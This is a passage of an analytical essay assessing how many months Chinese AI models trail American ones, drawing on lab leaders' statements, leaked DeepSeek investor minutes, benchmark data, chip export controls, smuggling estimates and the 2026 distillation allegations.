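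But Liang's distinction held up well. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed with R1 four months later. The delay had become very short, but DeepSeek was still following an American company. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) repeated Liang's remark about originality on 27 January 2025, the day American technology shares fell. The remark had been a criticism of Chinese industry in 2024, but after R1 it read more like a promise that DeepSeek had kept.

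R1 also encouraged much bolder claims. In 2025 Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the software company 360, was confident that China would win the AI race. His prediction, like Jensen Huang's similar remark that November, is too vague to judge because it had no measure of winning and no deadline.

### The Beijing summit of January 2026

A year after R1, the people building China's models were more cautious. On 10 January 2026, several of them spoke at AGI-Next, a summit that Zhipu and Tsinghua University held in Beijing. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) reported that speakers were pleased with China's progress in open models but warned about the gap with the best American models.

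Tang warned that "our gap might still be widening", although some people might think Chinese models had surpassed American ones (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026, translated transcript). He said American companies mostly kept their models closed, so China's success among open models made people in China more confident than they should be.

Tang was right about the year that had just ended, when the gap grew on Epoch AI's scale. The gap probably did not keep growing through the first half of 2026, since the best estimate for that summer was five or six months. Tang sounded more confident by June, when he told Elon Musk that China would match Fable 5 before early 2027.

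The moderator then asked the panel how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, called this a dangerous question because speakers at such events were not supposed to discourage people. Pressed for a number, he said 20 percent, adding that this was "already very optimistic". The Decoder reported the figure as less than 20 percent, which Lin didn't say, though his comment suggests he may have thought it.

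Lin gave two reasons related to computing power. He thought the United States had 10 to 100 times as much as China, and he said that serving customers used most of his own team's computing power, whereas American companies devoted a huge amount of theirs to research on the next generation of models. He knew about the second problem firsthand, but the figure of 10 to 100 times was an estimate about other people's chips. Even its lower end is at the top of the range that RAND's Lennart Heim gave for 2025.

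Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who had worked at OpenAI, answered the same question by calling the probability "quite high", though he and Lin agreed about most of the obstacles. Yao said that China needed to make its own lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, and to find business customers willing to pay for AI. Above all, it needed more people prepared to work on problems that nobody had yet shown to be solvable. He said that once somebody had proved a method worked, Chinese teams were confident of reproducing it within months. That describes the previous three years well, but it supports a forecast that China will stay close behind much more strongly than a forecast that it will lead.

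The answers can't be checked until some time between 2029 and 2031, and even then they will be hard to score. An American lead would be consistent with the estimate of 20 percent and would not clearly refute the estimate of "quite high".

### DeepSeek's two answers

DeepSeek wrote in its April 2026 technical report on V4 that the model "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months". On reasoning and agentic tasks, it compared V4 with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which the Council on Foreign Relations described as roughly half a year old. That comparison suggests a gap closer to six months than three. CAISI estimated a gap of eight months from its tests.

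Around the same time, Liang reportedly gave a much longer estimate in private, at a meeting with investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. Minutes of the meeting leaked in July. According to Zhang Yushuo's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, they put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, with about a twentieth of their computing power. The minutes also said DeepSeek aimed to narrow the lag to three to six months, which is where its technical report had already placed V4. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed that the minutes were genuine.

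Other accounts of the meeting give 6 to 18 months, probably because Liang did not settle on one figure. In the minutes, he says 12 months, then "12 to 18", "6 to 12" and finally "two years", all within a few sentences. He was speaking loosely and does not seem to have been reporting a measurement.

Liang may also have been comparing different models. The V4 report dealt with American models that anyone could use, while he was talking about the largest American models. He believed these used about 800 billion parameters at a time, compared with tens of billions for the largest Chinese ones. Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their models, so Liang, like the head of any Chinese laboratory, had to guess at much of the American side of the comparison.

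Liang attributed every difference between the two countries, including differences in talent, to computing power. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. In 2024 he had said that bans on chip shipments were DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been. He now mentioned China's smaller investment as well as the restrictions.

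His answers to investors complicate that explanation. In a translation by Momentum Asia (2026), he said that the gap in *post-training*, the stage that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from text, was mainly in high-quality data labelled by people. He said more money or chips would not help much, because the work took time and Chinese companies had started it in earnest only half a year earlier. He expected China to have largely dealt with the problem within a year, a forecast that can be checked in 2027.

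Liang also predicted more boldly in the minutes that Chinese models could be about as good as foreign ones within a year or two, and perhaps good enough to replace them by the end of 2026. He thought it was unrealistic for China to overtake the United States in everything with so much less computing power. The earlier date now looks too optimistic for the most demanding work, but many American companies had already replaced American models with Chinese ones for cheap, routine work.

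### What "months behind" means inside the laboratories

Nobody can divide research neatly into months, so a writer for the newsletter AI Proem asked people in Chinese laboratories what the phrase meant. Their explanation, in AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, goes roughly as follows:

1. An American company pays about $10 million for a set of labelled examples, and the seller agrees not to offer it to anyone else for one or two months.
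2. When that period ends, a Chinese company buys part of the set for $1 million to $2 million.
3. It uses the examples to post-train a model, often starting from one that DeepSeek has released openly.

On this account, much of the lag is time spent waiting for the data and then training on it. The account is based on off-the-record anecdotes, and AI Proem warned that it leaves out a lot of original engineering. Moonshot, for example, had published details of its own methods for generating training data.

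Zhang Chi, an assistant professor at Peking University who used to work at ByteDance, estimated the second part on the podcast *Into Asia*. According to a summary by the news site index.vn, he said Google could complete a full round of training in three months, while ByteDance needed about half a year. Adding one or two months of waiting for data to half a year of training gives a lag of seven or eight months. That is close to Epoch AI's average of seven, but this may be a coincidence, since post-training alone should take less time than a full round.

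Zhang Chi thought the gap might be widening. Besides slow training, he blamed worse chips, infrastructure and data, and a vicious circle in which nobody used Chinese models for important work, so their developers never got the feedback needed to improve them. If each round of training brought the same gain, a company that took twice as long per round as its rival would improve half as fast, and its forward-looking gap would be twice its backward-looking one. scaling01's estimates for Kimi K3 have about that ratio.

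But fast training did not keep Google ahead of the leading Chinese companies on the Artificial Analysis index. Zhang Chi's comparison may still have been right about ByteDance, which he knew firsthand, but a poor guide to Moonshot or DeepSeek.

He also complained that Chinese companies tuned their models to do well on tests, and said of the big companies' models, "I don't think they're good enough." His complaint is relevant to Stanford HAI's 2.7 percent figure, one of the most quoted of 2026. The Chinese model in that comparison, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, came from ByteDance. Stanford took the ratings from Arena, and a company can also tune a model to please Arena's voters.

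### State media and the "lowest on record"

The most confident Chinese assessments of 2026 relied largely on American data. China Daily said in October that the gap was the smallest on record, citing Bloomberg Intelligence and Stanford HAI. Fudan University's commentary on the Stanford report, published in April, accepted that the gap between the best models had "essentially closed". It based this on the Arena comparison, although it warned elsewhere that benchmarks no longer separated the leading models well. It also stressed the American lead in private investment. These sources show which foreign findings Chinese institutions chose to repeat, but they add little independent evidence about the models.

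China Daily also quoted two Chinese experts who disagreed. One of them, Zhang Yaqin, a Tsinghua dean, said that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek and was now two to three months behind. Measurements show less narrowing than that. Chinese models were only months behind by the time DeepSeek became famous, so his first figure was too high. His second matches Kimi K3's result on the Artificial Analysis index but is about half the lag on Epoch AI's broader index.

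Yu Xiaohui, a former head of the government think tank CAICT, gave a more accurate assessment. He considered Chinese models broadly comparable to American ones in basic abilities but weaker in difficult reasoning, tool use and original innovation. CAISI's tests had shown much the same pattern.

The government's own message has depended less on who is ahead. It has argued for how the world should govern AI, which China can do from second place. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, the government promoted "open source" and "inclusive AI" as part of that argument, as Zheng (2026) reported in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*.

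### Whether insiders judged better than outsiders

The table pairs Chinese estimates with ones that people outside China made at around the same time.

| Date | Chinese estimate | Outside estimate | Closer to the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Laboratory researchers: at least two or three years | Jeffrey Ding: one and a half to two years | Outsider, probably |
| Spring 2024 | Tsai: two years | Eric Schmidt: two to three years | Insider, but both were too high |
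| Early 2026 | Tang: the gap might be widening | Stanford HAI: "effectively closed" | Insider |
| Spring 2026 | DeepSeek: three to six months | CAISI: about eight months | Unclear; Epoch AI's scores allow five to eight |
| Second half of 2026 | Zhang Yaqin: two to three months | scaling01: about five months | Outsider |

Neither group was consistently more accurate, and their errors were not independent. In 2023, Chinese researchers overestimated the lag, and so did Helen Toner and her colleagues, who had asked them about it.

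The insiders were more useful on causes, which benchmark scores can't show. Liang pointed to imitation, Lin to customers using up his chips, and Yao to how quickly Chinese teams can copy a proven method. All three points help explain why China stayed close behind without taking the lead.

### What the speakers stood to gain

Researchers and companies can benefit from saying that China is behind. The AGI-Next panel ended with the moderator calling for more capital and computing power for Chinese AI. Tsai had a reason to mention the chip restrictions to a large foreign investor, because they could explain any weakness at Alibaba. Confident claims are also useful, because they please officials and can attract customers and shareholders.

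While raising funds, Lee and Liang both said they were behind, and in each case the admission suited the pitch. Lee was offering affordable models, so he did not need to promise the best one. Liang could present a lag of 12 to 18 months as an achievement for a company with a twentieth of the computing power, and more money would buy more chips. Knowing that a speaker wants investment is therefore not enough to tell whether he is likely to be overstating or understating the gap.

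DeepSeek also had reasons to avoid foreign attention, so it might well have played down its success. The day before it released V4, the White House accused Chinese organisations of copying American models on an industrial scale. American officials also said that DeepSeek had trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* noted that Liang, in the leaked minutes, said DeepSeek could get some "noncompliant" chips. But caution cannot have lowered DeepSeek's public estimate by much, because that estimate was more flattering than both CAISI's and Liang's private one.

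Statements that could hurt the speaker deserve more weight. Just after Zhipu listed its shares, Tang said that the gap might be widening, and Lin gave his 20 percent estimate to an audience that wanted encouragement. Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round, which suggests that he never meant the public to hear his estimate. It is therefore unlikely to have been propaganda, but he gave it to people whose money he wanted.

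## Which assumptions about data, chips, censorship and copying held up

Most forecasts about China's place in AI depended on a belief about what makes a country good at it. Kai-Fu Lee emphasized data, Eric Schmidt emphasized brain power, and Helen Toner and her colleagues expected strict rules and scarce chips to hold China back. Getting a date or ranking right or wrong doesn't show whether the underlying belief was sound, so these beliefs need checking separately from the forecasts.

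### Data from a larger population

Language models removed most of the data advantage that Lee expected China to have, because any developer can collect the public text these models learn from. In Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers train on, over 40 percent of pages are in English and only about 5 percent are in Chinese. But a Chinese company can download the English pages as easily as an American company can, so the size of a country's population made little difference.

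Developers now compete for other kinds of data. They pay experts to write example answers, and they buy *reinforcement learning environments*, simulated workplaces in which a model practises a task and gets a score. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes the Chinese industry that supplies such material as relatively underdeveloped. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors much the same about human-labelled data. American companies also have more money to buy this material.

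Lee's belief may hold up better in robotics. Chan (2026) told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Chinese local governments had helped set up laboratories where human operators produce training data for robots. China's many factories could be an advantage there, although Lee's argument was about consumers.

### Rules on what models may say

In 2023 it was reasonable to expect censorship to slow the development of Chinese language models. A draft rule that April would have made developers responsible for the accuracy of their training data and their models' output, which nobody knew how to guarantee.

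The final rules, which took effect in August, were much milder. They required developers to take effective steps to improve their training data, and they exempted any model that a company did not offer to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train and test a model before seeking approval. The rules delayed products in 2023 but did not hold back capability for long, since DeepSeek matched GPT-4 in May 2024.

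Chinese models are still censored, but mostly on subjects that maths and programming benchmarks don't cover. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Flash 76 pairs of comparable questions, with one question in each pair sensitive in China and the other not. The model scored 45 points higher for censorship on the sensitive questions. They then trained other models on its answers to financial questions, which improved those models' financial reasoning without making them more censored.

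Yu and colleagues work for a company that sells AI to financial firms, so the result suited them. They also found that a model trained on its own answers did just as well, so the Chinese teacher was not essential. Still, the experiment suggests that a model can be heavily censored on some subjects and useful on others. Nobody seems to have measured how much staff time Chinese companies spend on compliance, so the rules may still slow them a little.

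### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

Some doubted that China had enough people with the practical know-how to build frontier models. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution checked this for DeepSeek by tracing the careers of more than 200 researchers credited on its main papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of those had gone back to China.

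This is good evidence that a Chinese company can build a strong model with people who trained mostly in China. But it covers only DeepSeek, which was known for hiring locally. Some of its rivals have relied more on people with American experience, such as Yao Shunyu, who went from OpenAI to Tencent.

The United States still attracts many Chinese researchers. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang says they come for higher salaries, talented colleagues and access to much more computing power. If he is right, a shortage of chips also leads some of China's best people to leave, which partly supports Liang's claim that differences in talent are due to computing power.

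### How much computing power each country has

The belief that chips would be China's main weakness has held up best. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips, a ratio of about seven to one. Wang also puts the ratio at seven, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine.

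The American lead seems to be growing. In an earlier Epoch AI dataset, the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15 percent, a ratio of about five to one. Epoch AI's newer data counts different things, so the two datasets are only loosely comparable. But Yam News's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the newer data, says the American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

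According to Yam News, China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but 10 percent of the compute. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

According to Chan, Chinese chipmakers had nearly 41 percent of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had 90 percent or more before 2023. This gain may partly reflect restrictions on Nvidia's sales in China, so it does not show that China is about to escape its dependence on American chips. Chinese factories also struggle to make advanced chips in large numbers because they cannot buy the best machines. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. The Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate for 2026 of 1 to 2 percent, measured against all American output.

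### The controls and their gaps

The American rules left gaps from the start. The October 2022 controls restricted chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated just as fast as the restricted chips but exchanged data more slowly. It could legally sell them to China for about a year, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. When new rules stopped those sales in October 2023, Nvidia offered the H20, which is weaker but still good at running trained models. The US government restricted the H20 in April 2025 but relented that summer. In May 2025, RAND called officials' record "too little, too late", complaining that they had taken months to act on such chips despite warnings.

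Epoch AI estimates that smugglers also brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the AI compute in China, which implies a total of about two million. Across the full range of smuggling estimates, that total would vary from 1.6 million to 2.9 million, which alone makes estimates of the American lead quite uncertain.

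Other evidence points to smuggling on a similar scale. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) concludes from its data that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. One American data centre that Epoch AI studied uses about 1.1 gigawatts to run the equivalent of 700,000 H100s. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would power the equivalent of about 950,000 H100s, well within Epoch AI's range. There is also a suspicious gap in trade records. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

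Chinese companies could also rent American chips abroad, because the law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models this way in Southeast Asia. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) describes how the US government and American laboratories moved against smuggling, renting and distillation at the same time in November. It is too early to tell how much this will achieve. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, still described the government as choosing between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, with something in between the most likely result.

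### What a shortage of chips limits

Moonshot AI stopped selling new consumer subscriptions in July 2026, three days after it launched Kimi K3. According to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026), two days of requests had brought the company close to the limits of its computing clusters, and it reserved all its capacity for people who had already paid. Fortune (2024) reported similar rationing by the video company Kuaishou, which limited how many people could test its video-making model.

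The pause alone does not prove that export controls caused it, because a popular launch can overwhelm an American company too. Moonshot's training plans are better evidence. The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model* reported that Moonshot wanted Kimi K4 to be significantly larger than K3 but needed more of Nvidia's advanced chips to train it.

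A company with too few chips to serve its customers can still build a model that comes close to the world's best, because it trains the model once but has to run it again for every request. By Liang's account, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips in the spring of 2026. Those chips can supply 480,000 chip-hours a day, enough to repeat the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.788 million chip-hours, in less than six days.

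The same is true of much larger models, at least for China as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, an American model from 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If an H100 does 3.5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a tenth of China's two million chips could train a model on that scale in under three months. No Chinese company is likely to have that many chips in one place, but the arithmetic supports RAND's argument that a few strong models are possible with far fewer chips.

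Serving users is harder, because ten times as many users need roughly ten times as many chips. Releasing a model's weights partly solves this problem. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that once Moonshot lets others run Kimi K3, their computers can do work that Moonshot's own cannot. Moonshot gives up some revenue by doing this.

A shortage of chips also limits experiments, because developers test many ideas on small models before they commit to a large one. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast. On that estimate, research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute, since many experiments cannot start until earlier ones finish. By the same rule, a company with 20 times DeepSeek's compute would do research about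 4.5 times as fast.

Chinese companies have partly made up for this with efficiency. Fortune (2026) quoted Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, as saying, "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute." Chan's examples include a DeepSeek design, also adopted by Zhipu, that reduces the calculation needed to relate the words in a long text to one another. Anthropic replies that efficiency multiplies compute but cannot replace it, because finding better methods requires experiments, which require chips. That is true of methods a company develops itself, but Chinese companies also learn methods from others without doing the experiments.

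Anthropic also wants tighter controls on its competitors. Chan, who supports some controls, shares the worry that they may eventually speed up the growth of China's chip industry, but so far their slowing effect on China's AI developers is much easier to see.

### The distillation allegations of 2026

American companies and officials argue that much of China's progress is copied. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of similar conduct that month. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

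The National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made the broadest allegations in a joint report. According to Caixin, the agencies named six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu), said the Chinese government was "likely" aware, and called distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy. They alleged, for instance, that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on data from Anthropic's Fable 5.

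That allegation may well be true, but it can explain only part of Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 37 days before Moonshot launched K3. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the last stages of training, as the agencies describe, but it would have had to do most of the earlier work without them. It could have used older Claude models for longer.

The agencies also said that DeepSeek had used distilled data to train R1, and that its claim to have needed very little computing power was therefore false. In 2025 DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but said that the web pages they had used to train its base model probably contained some text written by AI. Even if the allegation is right, DeepSeek's count of its own chip-hours could be accurate, because it would leave out the computing that American companies did when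 their models produced the distilled data.

OpenAI and Anthropic have an interest in the outcome because they compete with the companies they accuse. Some of those who urge restraint have an interest too. In July, Jensen Huang of Nvidia published a letter, also signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, that asked policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with taking data without permission. Nvidia would like to sell to China, and Meta and Hugging Face distribute open models. Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that borrowing goes both ways. However, American developers who build on Chinese open-weight models are using models that Chinese companies chose to give away.

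### How much distillation explains

Volume is one measure of distillation's importance. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion *tokens*, the words and parts of words that a model processes. Epoch AI estimates that the worked examples used to train R1 came to 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS concludes that the extracted data would exceed R1's examples "by orders of magnitude" even if the three companies had shared it equally. But an equal share would be 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as much as R1's examples, so "about one order of magnitude" would be closer. That would still be a lot of data for the later stages of training, but very little for the first stage, since DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

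CNAS also argues that it would be a "remarkable strategic error" for these companies to put so much effort into distillation if it weren't worthwhile. It probably is worthwhile, but their effort is weak evidence of how much they gain from it. Anthropic has charged $15 per million tokens for the output of its mid-range Claude models. At that price, even 400 billion tokens would cost $6 million, so a modest improvement would justify the expense.

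A proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that each training run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing test scores doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models do better at programming than at abstract puzzles, perhaps because programming skill is easier to copy or because companies work hardest on skills they can sell.

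DeepSeek forecast internally that its lag of three to six months could grow to nine without distillation, which would mean that distillation shortens the lag by about three to six months. This seems to be the only estimate of the effect in months. The people who made that guess knew what data the company had used and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its dependence on distillation in private.

Chan told Congress that distillation was serious but did not fully explain China's progress, because it can improve a model only so far and because American researchers recognise original work in Chinese papers. Chan's account fits the evidence better than the agencies' description of distillation as "the core". DeepSeek's estimate implies that China would be further behind without distillation, but by less than the "years" many people expected in 2023.

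### What would happen if American companies slowed down

In December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer argued in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that people should ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They were writing for readers who want a slower pace for safety, but their question also draws attention to how much Chinese capability depends on the United States, which the usual figures leave out. They divide that capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and the use of American models as research tools.

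A hypothetical example shows why the division matters. Suppose both countries' models gain 20 points a year on some scale, and China is 10 points, or six months, behind. Then suppose American companies slow to 10 points a year, and the derived part of China's progress slows in proportion while the homegrown part continues as before.

| China's yearly gain before the slowdown | China's yearly gain after it | Time until China catches up |
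|---|---|---|
| 20 homegrown, 0 derived | 20 | 1 year |
| 12 homegrown, 8 derived | 16 | 1 year 8 months |
| 4 homegrown, 16 derived | 12 | 5 years |

China starts six months behind in every row, so measuring the present gap could not distinguish these cases. The example is simplified, because smuggled chips would keep working even if American companies slowed down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect an American slowdown to slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and fewer advances to steal. They are surely right about the direction, but the size of the effect depends on the same unknown share.

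### Why a follower can stay months behind

A follower saves much of the money the leader spends finding out what works, including on ideas that fail. DeepSeek, for example, knew from OpenAI's first reasoning model that such a model was possible, even though OpenAI kept the method secret.

Meanwhile every level of capability gets cheaper to reach. A rough calculation shows how this turns a large shortage of chips into a short delay. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose that better methods also cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year. (Dario Amodei's guess of fourfold was for cost, which includes cheaper chips.) The leader's *effective compute*, which counts both improvements, then grows fifteenfold a year. If the follower learns the same methods at once and its compute grows just as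 fast, then:

lag in months = 12 × log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(15)

| Comparison | Leader's compute as a multiple of the follower's | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| A leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart, by Parrack's estimate | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| The two countries' totals, from Epoch AI's shares | 7 | 8.6 |
| The leading American companies and DeepSeek, by Liang's estimate | 20 | 13.3 |

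The first result is close to the lag of five or six months that the best measurements showed for the summer of 2026, and the last falls within the 12 to 18 months that Liang reportedly gave investors. The inputs are so rough that the close match is partly luck. The time methods take to spread would lengthen the lag, and distillation would shorten it.

The formula is more useful for showing how slowly the lag grows as the leader's compute advantage increases. Each doubling of that advantage adds only about three months. Anthropic hopes that closing the gaps in the controls and stopping distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months, and it cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times China's compute. By this calculation, that ratio alone would put China less than 11 months behind. A 24-month lead would require a ratio of 225 to one,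 unless the follower also found it much harder to learn what the leader had discovered.
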